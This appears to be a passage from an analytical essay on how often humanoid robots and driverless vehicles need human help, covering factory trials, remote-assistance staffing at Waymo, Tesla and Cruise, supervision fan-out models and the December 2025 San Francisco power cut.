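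The robot could have failed at some drinks during its 13 hours of operation. The test allowed 200 seconds for a double espresso. If the robot had attempted one every 200 seconds, it would have made 234 attempts, and a 90% success rate would imply about 23 failures. Some of those failures might not need a person's help. A drink that takes 210 seconds counts as a failure even though the customer still gets coffee, and most of the failures in box folding came from running out of time. A dropped filter holder also counts as one failure, but it could stop the work until someone picks it up.

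Researchers also define success in ways that suit a laboratory. In *LA4VLA*, a book counts as shelved if at least half of it is inside the shelf. The robot passes the button task if it presses the right button at least once within the time limit, so it could press a wrong one first and still pass. Neither standard would be good enough in a factory where the next machine depended on the result.

Researchers often test a robot too few times to tell how much help it would need. *VITA-VLA* (2025) bases its real-world success rates on 40 attempts per task and calls this a robust measure. Forty attempts are enough to separate a good policy from a poor one, but if a robot succeeds in 36 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 4% to 23%. To show with the same confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, researchers would need about 3,000 consecutive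 successes.

### Humanoids at BMW, Siemens, GXO and Schaeffler

Factories and warehouses provide far more repetitions, but most of the figures come from the companies that make the robots. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* covers a deployment in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Humanoid (2026) reports on its trial at Siemens' electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* gives totals for its Digit robot at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. In *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, Sellers (2026) covers Digit's work at the car-parts maker Schaeffler, citing Agility's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The totes in the table are reusable crates.

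| Robot and site | Task | Duration | Published result | Measured or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW Spartanburg | Loading sheet metal for welding | 11 months, over 1,250 running hours | Over 90,000 parts; no success or intervention rate | Figure |
| HMND 01, Siemens Erlangen | Moving totes from a stack to a conveyor | Two weeks | 60 moves an hour, success above 90% | Humanoid and Siemens |
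| Digit, GXO Flowery Branch | Moving totes | Not stated | Over 100,000 totes, about 98% accuracy "while on-task" | Agility Robotics |
| Digit, Schaeffler | Moving totes | Not stated | About 25,000 totes, about 98% accuracy | Agility, as cited by Sellers |

At BMW, the robot took metal parts from racks and placed three at a time on a fixture, within a tolerance of 5 millimetres. Conventional robots then welded them. Each cycle was supposed to take 84 seconds. At that speed, loading 90,000 parts in 30,000 cycles would take 700 hours, but the robot ran for 1,250 hours, averaging 150 seconds a cycle. Waiting for the line, testing and slow loading could all explain the difference, and Figure does not break it down. The running time equals 125 ten-hour shifts, which fits Figure's mention of six months of daily running better than the 11 months it gives for the whole deployment.

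Figure also set two reliability targets. The robot was to put all three parts in place in more than 99% of cycles in a shift, and nobody was to pause or reset it during the shift. Figure reports neither result, although it says it logged every intervention. The robot could meet the first target and still miss the second. At one cycle every 84 seconds, a ten-hour shift contains about 430 cycles, and about four of them would fail at a success rate of exactly 99%. The robot could then meet the second target only if it corrected those failures itself or left them for someone further down the line. Figure does say that the robot's forearm was the part that failed most often, and neither target measures the repair work that such failures lead to.

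The Erlangen trial shows how a performance figure can become inflated when others repeat it. Humanoid's announcement lists "uptime exceeding 8 hours" and, separately, more than 30 minutes of continuous autonomous work. Siemens, in an article on its robot trials, describes the eight hours as daily operating time. The business news site Verdict reported them as more than eight hours of continuous operation, which the announcement does not support, because a robot can be available all day and still need help every half hour.

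Humanoid also lists two success rates, "overall" and "autonomous", both above 90%. It does not define the difference, but the overall rate presumably includes moves completed with human help. The 30-minute figure is a check on the autonomous rate. At 60 moves an hour, the robot makes 30 moves in 30 minutes. If each move has a 90% chance of success and failures are independent, the chance of completing all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At 98% it would be 55%. So either the robot's success rate was well above 90%, or it recovered from some failures by itself, or the half hour was one of its better ones.

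Digit's 98% figure is hard to interpret because it applies only "while on-task", which may exclude time when the robot stood still with a fault. If it is the share of totes moved correctly, Digit failed to move about 2,000 of the 100,000 totes at GXO correctly, and about 500 of the 25,000 at Schaeffler. Agility Robotics reports more than 65,000 operating hours across all sites, but moving the GXO and Schaeffler totes at 60 an hour would take only about 2,100 hours. The remaining hours may include work for other customers, slower work or waiting. The company's fleet software tracks the mean time between incidents, which is close to what a customer would want to know, but the announcement doesn't give that figure.

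It is also unclear how much these deployments show about learned policies. Figure mentions hand-eye coordination algorithms and calibration tools, and tote handling is repetitive enough that programmed routines could do part of it. The robots at BMW and GXO may have succeeded partly because their jobs were narrow.

### From failures to interventions

A success rate becomes more informative when combined with the pace of work. If a robot makes *n* attempts an hour, succeeds in a fraction *s* of them, and a fraction *q* of its failures need a person, people have to help

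*n*(1 − *s*)*q*

times an hour, plus any stops for other reasons, such as a broken forearm. The table gives the number of failures for a robot that attempts 60 moves an hour, the pace at Erlangen.

| Success rate | Failures an hour | Failures in an 8-hour shift | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 48 | 10 minutes |
| 98% | 1.2 | about 10 | 50 minutes |
| 99% | 0.6 | about 5 | 100 minutes |
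| 99.9% | 0.06 | about 0.5 | 17 hours |

If every failure needed a person, a robot would have to succeed 99.8% of the time to average only one call for help per shift. If it could fix nine out of ten failures itself, 98% would be enough. Estimating how often a robot needs help therefore requires *q*, the share of failures that need a person, which companies seldom publish. The figures for BMW, Erlangen, GXO and Schaeffler don't include it. A robot that grasps again after a miss has a low *q*, but one that tips a crate over onto the conveyor may need help every time.

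Raising a robot's success rate from 90% to 98% can decide whether it is worth having. Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot attempts 60 tote moves an hour and each failure needs a person for two minutes. At 90% success, helping the robot takes 12 minutes of every hour. A worker who can move a tote in 12 seconds could do all 60 moves in that time, so the robot saves no labour. At 98%, the help falls to 2.4 minutes an hour, a saving of about 80%, provided that the worker has something useful to do in between.

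### What a robot's hour costs

Agility plans to rent out its next model, Digit 5, for about $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, an investor's analysis of the company's filing, puts warehouse labour at $24 to $28 an hour with benefits or agency fees. At those rates, renting the robot costs as much as paying a worker for 300 to 350 hours a month, or about two shifts a day.

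That comparison assumes that an hour of robot work replaces an hour of human work. If Digit worked at half a person's pace, the break-even point at $26 an hour would rise from about 330 hours a month to about 650, which is nearly every hour in the month. If it matched a person's pace but needed 12 minutes of help an hour, the break-even point would be about 410 hours. Agility expects Digit 5 to work for more than 20 hours a day, charging itself in nine minutes after every 90 minutes of work, which would be enough to cover two shifts. But many warehouses do not have two full shifts of work for it all year.

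Agility's sales do not yet show that customers find its robots worth the money. The company had net sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. Sankar calculates that almost two thirds of those sales went to parties connected with the company. Its order book of more than $300 million comes from one customer, which ordered 1,000 robots over three years, and depends on the robots meeting agreed milestones. That customer also receives rights to buy Agility shares as the robots go into service, so the order is weaker evidence that the robots pay for themselves. *Nvidia-Backed Agility Robotics Goes Public at $2.5B in Humanoid Robot Milestone* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the company has traded on the Nasdaq since 5 November 2026. Investors will therefore see its revenue regularly, whether or not it publishes how often its robots need help.

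BMW is now trying a Figure robot at Spartanburg on a different job, moving components from containers into trolleys. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* reports that Ulrich Wieland, BMW's logistics vice president, told the New York Times that humanoids are "still slower than humans", though developing quickly. BMW is a customer with an interest in the project's success, so it has little reason to understate the robot's speed.

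In the same article, Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs. Car plants have already automated much of their work, which also limits what a humanoid can add. General Motors is experimenting with robots that have arms and hands but no legs, and Renault has introduced one without a head. Supporters say a human-shaped robot fits existing aisles and shelves and can change jobs without a rebuilt workstation. It would have a strong advantage if it did many jobs, but the deployments at BMW, Erlangen, GXO and Schaeffler each involved one narrow task. A robot also doesn't need a humanoid body to use a learned policy. HMND 01 moves on wheels, and Physical Intelligence got its results with a fixed pair of arms.

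### Shipments and forecasts

Robot makers shipped close to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to the market researcher IDC, which Sellers cites. About 30% of them (roughly 7,500) went into real-world work, up from 16% (about 3,000) in 2025. The other 70% went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres. Some of these robots create work for human operators, because collecting training data often means teleoperating a robot through the same task repeatedly.

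IDC expects annual shipments of humanoid robots to exceed 750,000 by 2030. Gartner, another research firm, predicts that through 2028 fewer than 100 companies will take humanoids beyond the experimental stage, and fewer than 20 will put them into production in manufacturing or supply chains. Both forecasts can be right, because IDC counts robots while Gartner counts companies, and a few large buyers could account for many of the robots. Gartner also expects wheeled, purpose-built robots to do better than humanoids in busy warehouses for now.

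Tesla began building its Optimus humanoid on a production line in Fremont, California, in the last quarter of 2026. Elon Musk told investors in October that output would grow slowly, that reaching 20,000 robots a week would take at least a year, and that sales to other companies would begin around the end of 2027. That rate is about a million robots a year, more than IDC forecasts for the whole world in 2030. Musk's earlier plan for a hyper-automated car factory is a reason to be cautious about this schedule. Even if Tesla meets it, production figures don't measure how many of the robots can work without help.

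### When a demonstration has a hidden operator

The equipment people use to record training data can also make a robot look more capable than it is. A teleoperator in the next room watches through the robot's cameras and moves its hands, and a film of this looks much the same as one of a robot controlled by a policy. Viewers then credit the robot with the operator's ability to recognise objects, understand a spoken request and recover from a slip. The film shows that the motors and hands can perform the task, but it provides no evidence that the software can control them to do so.

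In January 2024, Musk posted a video on X in which Optimus took a shirt from a basket and folded it on a table. He did not mention an operator. Viewers noticed a gloved hand at the edge of the picture, moving in time with the robot's hand. In a follow-up post, Musk wrote that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously.

Partial help is harder to spot. A policy might make nine moves out of ten while a remote operator makes the tenth, and an observer on the factory floor would see no one helping. The robot could have a published success rate close to 100% and no on-site interventions, yet still need an operator on shift. A customer can test for this by recording every remote command during the trial, or by disconnecting the robot from the network for an hour and counting the tasks it completes. The second test is fair only if the policy runs on the robot's own computer, since otherwise disconnecting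 it would stop even an autonomous robot.

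## Remote staff behind driverless vehicles

Driverless taxis and trucks also depend on people whom passengers and bystanders cannot see. The American companies that run them openly employ office staff to answer the vehicles' requests for help, but they don't publish how often these come. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, likens the job at the truck company Aurora to that of a dispatcher who passes information to a human driver. Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish, whereas Waymo's agents answer one request at a time.

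### From request to answer

Both companies were replying to Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, who questioned seven operators in February 2026. Their letters describe what happens when a vehicle requests help. Suppose a taxi reaches a hotel entrance where cones and a parked coach block the usual lane. Its software recognises that the layout is unusual, stops the car and contacts the remote centre. An agent sees the outside camera views and the path that the software proposes. In a similar case in Motional's letter, the agent can approve the proposed path or suggest another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get round the blockage. The software then checks the scene again and moves the car only if the path is clear.

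According to Waymo's letter, its cars also send requests when they could proceed with confidence but might benefit from more context, and they keep driving while they wait. Each request goes to an available agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of question. Some questions are as simple as whether the car is empty or clean, while others call for a path around an obstacle. An answer takes seconds on average, and by then the car has usually resolved the question by itself. The agent then returns to a pool and may next help a car in another city.

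The software can also postpone or refuse the advice. In one of Waymo's videos, a taxi receives a suggested route but waits because it detects a cyclist about to cross that route. Once the road is clear, the taxi backs up to make room, then rejoins the road at the agent's suggestion. If nobody answers, an Aurora truck is supposed to reach safety without help, for instance by pulling off the freeway. A Motional car that remote agents can't help stays stopped in a minimal risk condition, and the company may send someone to it.

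These checks work best against advice that would cause a collision, because the sensors can detect an object in the path. They are weaker when the advice is wrong about a traffic rule. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his investigation, cites a federal finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from an agent.

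Waymo gives its most difficult cases to an event response team, which works only in the United States. After a collision, team members talk to the passengers and the police, collect the data that regulators require and arrange towing. They also have one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a taxi has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a team member can make it move forward at 2 mph, with its wheels at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Waymo wrote in February 2026 that it had used this tool only in training.

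Waymo also cites a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD. The auditors spent several days at a remote centre and checked, among other things, whether the work met an industry definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. An outside inspection is better evidence than Waymo's own account, but this one did not cover how often the cars need help.

### Remote driving at Tesla

Tesla lets its remote staff drive its cars as a last resort. They first try advising the car, changing its route, rebooting its systems or moving it a short distance forwards or backwards. According to Tesla's letter, they can take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less (another passage says it must be standing still), and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says it allows this so that a badly placed car can get out of the way without waiting for a first responder or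 an employee to move it.

Five Tesla robotaxis have crashed while a remote operator was driving, according to *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026). In July 2025, an operator in Austin drove a car up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator hit a construction barricade in the same city at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that neither car had passengers, but both carried a safety monitor, an employee who rides along to watch the car. A third car hit a tree stump in Houston in May 2026. In August, a car in Dallas touched a parked SUV at 0.4 mph while trying to pass between it and a concrete mixer, and another car hit a dumpster in an Austin alley at about 1 mph.

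Lambert points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but companies file these reports only after crashes, so takeovers without a crash don't appear in them. Electrek (2026), the site he writes for, acknowledged in an earlier article that nobody can calculate a crash rate because Tesla does not disclose how often its operators step in. Five crashes would be one in ten takeovers if operators had stepped in 50 times, but one in a thousand if they had stepped in 5,000 times.

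Remote operators were driving in five of Tesla's 36 reported robotaxi incidents, or 14%. If remote driving is as rare as Tesla describes, they drove far less than 14% of the miles, so they crashed more often per mile than the software did. They take over only when the software is already stuck, often in a tight space, so this comparison is not a fair test of their skill. It still shows that handing a difficult manoeuvre to a remote operator has risks of its own.

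The speed limit keeps the damage small. *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), an article on the enthusiast site Tesla Mag, summarises Tesla's own safety report, which covers 3.1 million miles driven without an employee on board between January and October 2026. The report includes crashes under remote control and lists no injuries, but it leaves out injuries in crashes where the robotaxi did not make the first contact.

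### How much the delay matters

Markey's office also asked how long a signal takes to travel between a vehicle and its remote staff. The table gives the one-way delays from the office's report, in milliseconds. These delays exclude the time an agent needs to look at the scene and respond.

| Company | Usual delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | Not published |
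| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 | Not published |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published |

Waymo's two delay figures are medians, although Markey's office treats the usual delays as averages. Half of Waymo's signals take longer than the median, which doesn't show how much longer. Motional's signals probably take longer to reach the agent than to return, because video contains far more data than a reply.

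Delay is most dangerous in remote driving. At 10 mph, a car covers 4.5 metres a second. If signals took 250 milliseconds each way, the car would travel about 2.2 metres after an obstacle appeared on camera before a command to brake could arrive, even if the operator reacted instantly. Markey's report cites research by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Of the seven companies, only Tesla allows remote driving on the road, and it did not publish its delay times.

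In remote assistance, the software brakes and steers, so the delay mainly affects how current the agent's picture is. Zoox's letter says that even if an agent works from an old image, the car will not follow advice that conflicts with what its own sensors detect. Markey's report replies that a vehicle in sudden danger needs up-to-date guidance. However, none of the companies describes using agents to respond to sudden danger, and an agent who takes several seconds to answer could not prevent a collision even if the connection had no delay.

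Waymo and Markey also disagree about how much distance affects the delay. Waymo argues that the route through the network matters far more, and notes that its two American centres have the same delay though they are over 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office answers that the delay from the Philippines is two thirds longer. Light in an optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least 60 milliseconds to cover the roughly 12,000 kilometres between the Philippines and Arizona. Distance can explain more than half of the extra 100 milliseconds. But the extra delay adds only a fifth of a second to a round trip, which matters little when the whole exchange takes several seconds.

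### The missing intervention rates

Markey sent the same 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In one, he asked how often remote staff help, per mile or per trip, and how often their input changes the vehicle's plan. All seven refused to give a figure.

The companies gave different explanations for not disclosing how often remote staff assist their vehicles. Aurora replied only that the frequency varies. May Mobility argued in its letter that the numbers would be misleading because companies measure these sessions in different ways. Nuro cited security, privacy and commercial secrecy, and Tesla left the question out of its numbered answers, citing trade secrets. Waymo confirmed that it tracks requests by city and time of day, and wrote that the rate per mile had fallen materially. It called the raw number of requests immaterial because its cars resolve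 most of them on their own, and added that competitors could use the data to judge its engineering progress.

Companies can answer the objection that raw numbers mislead by publishing a breakdown along with them. Commercial secrecy is a more serious objection, but they could still give the figures to a regulator in confidence.

Motional came closest to an answer, but its percentages don't show whether its cars need help less often. About 90% of its remote sessions concerned unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, and about 6% did by March 2026. Suppose its cars made 100 requests over some distance in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other ten stayed constant, the new share would mean fewer than one obstacle request and about 11 requests in total, a fall of almost 90%. But the share would also be 6% if the cars still made 100 requests over that distance, six about obstacles and 94 about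 other things.

The investigation also found large differences in staffing. Only Waymo has remote staff outside the United States. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and hold local driving licences, although Waymo trains them on American road rules. Markey objects that these licences are no substitute for an American test. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work just under seven hours a day, excluding breaks, with ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate these practices and is preparing a bill to regulate them.

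### Do remote staff make the cars less autonomous?

Markey argues that if people often help these cars, then the cars "still rely heavily on human intervention" and the companies have exaggerated the cars' autonomy. Waymo answers that its agents only advise and that the "vast majority" of requests are resolved before an agent replies.

Waymo's staffing is the best public evidence of how much help its cars could be getting. In February 2026, it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, including the event response team, for 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 vehicles. Each week, the fleet drove more than four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes of work a week, which is less than two minutes per ride even if they are never idle. People therefore cannot be secretly driving the taxis most of the time.

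Waymo's fleet has since grown to 4,000 vehicles in 15 cities as of December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. Waymo has not published a new number of agents and may have hired more, so dividing the December fleet by February's 70 agents, which gives 57 vehicles each, would not be evidence of progress.

Even two minutes of remote help per ride could be essential, since a taxi that needs ten seconds of help to leave a blocked street can't finish the trip without it. Waymo's and Zoox's planning suggests that they could not run a normal service without remote agents. Waymo forecasts requests for help so it can schedule enough staff. When Zoox's remote staff are too busy, the company may call in more of them, move sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to passengers.

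Markey's report also draws on the companies' safety measures. Some cars pull over when they lose the connection, and the report takes this as a sign that they depend on remote staff to get through dangerous situations. That doesn't follow, because a car that pulls over by itself has reached safety without help, as level 4 requires. It may need help to finish its journey, but not for its immediate safety.

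A driverless vehicle can create a problem by stopping. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that a malfunction in the Chinese city of Wuhan left at least 100 robotaxis stopped in the middle of the road, and that stopped robotaxis have also blocked traffic in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Atlanta and San Antonio. That many stopped cars can obstruct ambulances, and if they all need a person at once, the remote centre may not have enough staff to respond.

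### What Cruise disclosed in 2023

The same dispute arose earlier over Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and that time the company gave figures. In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars ran over and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The New York Times then reported that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, replied on the forum Hacker News that the figure was how often the cars opened a session with a remote agent. He wrote that many sessions ended before the agent had looked, and that the cars received remote help for 2% to 4% of their driving time. Cruise said its cars opened a session every four to five miles. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

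Together, Vogt's two figures imply that the average session lasted about 50 seconds, which is 3% of the 27 minutes a car takes to drive 4.5 miles at an assumed average speed of 10 mph. If many sessions ended almost at once, others must have lasted for minutes. The rate of one session every four or five miles therefore covers both trivial questions and real difficulties, and Cruise did not publish how many there were of each.

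At the same speed, 2% to 4% of driving time is 7 to 14 seconds of help per mile. Waymo's 70 agents could have supplied at most about 11 seconds per mile in February 2026. The true figure was lower, because the agents were presumably idle part of the time and some of their work involved the police and tow trucks. But the staffing numbers alone don't show that Waymo's cars needed much less help than Cruise's had.

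Chinese driverless-car companies report their remote staffing as a ratio of people to cars. A newsletter that Human Progress reposted says that regulators there long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles and later relaxed the rule. It also says that the robotaxi company Pony.ai announced a ratio of one to 20 in 2025 and was aiming for one to 30 by the end of that year. This account is secondhand. The Chinese staff may also have had to watch the cars continuously, whereas Waymo's agents do not. If so, fewer cars per person would partly reflect a different job or a legal requirement, and not necessarily worse software.

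### Data that would settle the dispute

Waymo's claim that the "vast majority" of requests resolve before anyone answers doesn't show how often its cars need a person. In two hypothetical fleets, each car makes a request every ten miles. Cars in the first fleet resolve 99% of requests themselves and need a person once every 1,000 miles, while cars in the second resolve 80% and need a person once every 50 miles. Both companies could truthfully say that most requests resolve before anyone answers, but the second fleet would depend on remote staff 20 times as often.

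Three undisclosed figures would show whether Markey's reading or Waymo's is right: the number of requests per 1,000 miles, the share in which an agent's answer changed what the car did, and the share in which the car would have stayed stuck without an answer. The third is the most important and the hardest to measure, because when an agent answers quickly, no one can see what the car would have done alone. A company could estimate it by waiting a minute before answering a random sample of non-urgent requests and counting the cars that moved on by themselves. Logs from periods when a remote centre was overloaded would give a rougher estimate without deliberate delays.

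Regulators would also need to know how often agents give bad advice and how often the software rejects it. All the companies describe the software as a safeguard against agents' mistakes. The school-bus case shows that this safeguard can fail, but not how often. Agents could safely handle more complicated questions if the software caught 99 out of 100 bad suggestions than if it caught only half.

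### Charging, cleaning and recovery

Remote agents are a small part of the staff behind a robotaxi fleet. Waymo's letter lists mechanics, electricians who build and maintain the charging equipment, security guards, managers, people who prepare the cars for passengers, and professional drivers who test the technology. Others tow away cars that can't continue. A taxi driver does some of this work between fares, such as refuelling the car and wiping the back seat, but someone else has to do it when the car has no driver.

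Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a worker at one of Waymo's depots in the San Francisco area, and Jalopnik summarised the interview in *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*. The worker made sure that cars parked in the right places and recharged, that their data were collected, and that any technical problems were fixed. Cleaners dealt with vomit and faeces, especially on weekend nights, and once with two pigs' heads a passenger had left in the back. The worker had a week of training, earned $29 an hour from the contractor Transdev, and learned which depot to go to only two hours before each shift.

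Jalopnik says each depot has about 70 workers, while "just 70 people" give remote help to Waymo's whole fleet. The second number is misleading because Waymo's figure counts only the agents on duty at any one time. Covering 70 posts around the clock takes about 290 people working 40 hours a week. Depot workers probably still outnumber remote agents by a wide margin. Waymo operated in 14 cities at the time of the article, and one 70-person depot in each would mean almost 1,000 people charging, cleaning and parking its cars.

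## How many machines one person can supervise

In February 2026, Waymo had one remote agent on duty for about every 43 vehicles. The number of machines one person can supervise depends mainly on how long each machine works without help and how long the help takes.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Robotics researchers call the first of these the neglect time and the second the interaction time. A machine that works alone for a time *NT* and then needs help for a time *IT* occupies a person for *IT* out of every *NT* + *IT*. The number of machines that would fill one person's time completely is therefore

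fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT* = *NT*/*IT* + 1.

If a machine runs for 29.5 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs 30 seconds of help, the fan-out, or number of machines one person can supervise, is 29.5/0.5 + 1 = 60. At any moment 59 machines are working and the person is helping the other one. In teleoperation the neglect time is close to zero, so the fan-out is close to one. If a humanoid runs for ten minutes between failures and needs two minutes of help each time, the fan-out is six.

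The formula comes from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, in which they warn that neglect time and interaction time are not independent. Engineers might build a robot that can work alone for much longer but needs its instructions written in formal logic. If that doubled the neglect time to 59 minutes but raised the interaction time to two minutes, the fan-out would fall from 60 to about 30. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) applies the same reasoning to any other work an operator could do while a robot runs alone.

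### Races with 18 robots

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with simulated robots. Eight people at identical workstations raced for prize money. Each had 18 robots and had to find ten targets in a maze, each part of which stayed dark until a robot reached it. The three types of robot differed only in how they dealt with obstacles. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots making progress at any moment.

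| Robot type | What it does at an obstacle | Fan-out, 35% obstacle density | Fan-out, 22% obstacle density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounce | Bounces off and keeps trying to get closer to its goal | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plan | Plans a way round the obstacles within its sensor range | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Better software and an easier maze both raised the fan-out, as the formula predicts. But even in the best case, about half of the 18 robots stood still. These numbers therefore measure how many robots a busy person can keep moving when there is no limit on how long the others wait.

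The experiment also showed why fan-out is hard to predict from a robot's abilities alone. At first, Olsen and Wood measured neglect time by giving a robot a random goal and timing it until it got stuck. The figures were too high because people didn't leave the robots alone that long. They redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or set it short goals because they didn't trust it with long ones. People would probably trust real robots even less, since the simulated ones never crashed.

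Interaction time also grew with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: checking which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. The first two take longer when there are more robots. When they varied the speed of the bounce robots in one test, people kept 1.62 of the fastest robots moving and 4.44 of the slowest, and the effort per intervention was about 40% higher with the slowest. This evidence is indirect because they calculated the effort from the fan-out instead of timing it.

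A team with a lower fan-out can get more work done. The fastest robots in that test moved five times as fast as the slowest. Multiplying speed by the number of moving robots gives 24 for the fast team and 13 for the slow one, so the fast team covered almost twice as much ground despite its lower fan-out.

### Waiting for an operator

The basic formula assumes that the machines take turns. In practice two may need help at once, and one of them has to wait. Later researchers, among them the engineer Missy Cummings, added waiting time to the formula:

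fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + waiting time) + 1.

Waiting time includes time a machine spends in a queue and time it loses because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help or needs to understand a new situation. If the operator in the first example needs 20 seconds to understand the scene before giving 30 seconds of help, the fan-out falls from 60 to about 36. If the machine also spends 40 seconds in a queue, the fan-out falls to about 21.

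The length of the queue depends on how many machines share the operator, and it can be calculated with queueing theory. If the neglect and interaction times vary at random around the averages in the first example, an operator with 60 machines would be busy 91% of the time. Each machine would wait almost three minutes on average for its 30 seconds of help. With 40 machines, the average wait would be about 47 seconds. So if machines can't wait long for help, one operator can supervise far fewer of them than the basic formula suggests.

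Sharing operators across a large fleet shortens waits. In an invented example, 3,000 vehicles each request help once an hour, and each answer takes one minute on average, so an average of 50 people are busy answering. If 70 people are on duty and any of them can take any request, about one request in 200 has to wait. If each of the 70 instead handled a separate group of about 43 vehicles, the average wait would be about two minutes. With a shared pool of only 55 people, more than a third of requests would wait, for about 12 seconds on average.

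These results depend on vehicles requesting help independently of one another. In a fleet of 3,000, independent requests almost never bunch up enough to occupy 70 people at once. But a flood, a software fault or a street festival can make hundreds of vehicles request help at the same time. If every vehicle suddenly made three requests an hour, the fleet would need 150 people. Seventy people could answer only 70 of the 150 requests arriving each minute, so the queue would at first grow by 80 vehicles a minute. If vehicles couldn't move until someone answered, roughly 650 would be stuck after ten minutes. The queue would eventually stop growing, because stuck vehicles make no new requests, but by then about 1,600 would be stuck and each would wait 23 minutes for an answer. Even if the surge ended after ten minutes, the staff would need more than 20 minutes to clear the backlog.

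### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm they can proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it began deploying its cars, and that they worked in smaller outages. This time they caused "a concentrated spike" in requests, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

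Waymo (2026) gave the timing in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests rose far above their usual number, and cars waiting for an answer stayed stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it after the rest.

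Several accounts of the power cut wrongly report the number of stops as the number of cars. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, nearly twice as many as were in the area. The Voice of San Francisco notes that some cars must have stopped more than once, and the average was about two stops per car. Waymo says the count includes stops for ordinary traffic, so it doesn't show how many cars were waiting for an agent.

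Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo hasn't published how many crossings required an agent's answer or how long the answers took, but if every crossing had required a 30-second answer, the total would have been about 58 hours. Seventy agents with nothing else to do could have finished that in 50 minutes, so the total number of dark signals doesn't explain the overload. The requests must have come close together, taken unusually long to answer or come repeatedly from the same cars, or too few agents were free to take them. Waymo published its figure of 70 agents two months later and hasn't said how many were on duty that evening.

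The delays also affected emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed for the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a city transit vehicle for 41. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city probably missed some incidents, because its staff put emergency work ahead of record-keeping.

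Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides. Cars already on the road still had to finish trips, park or drive back through the blackout. The backlog in the queueing example also continues after the surge ends.

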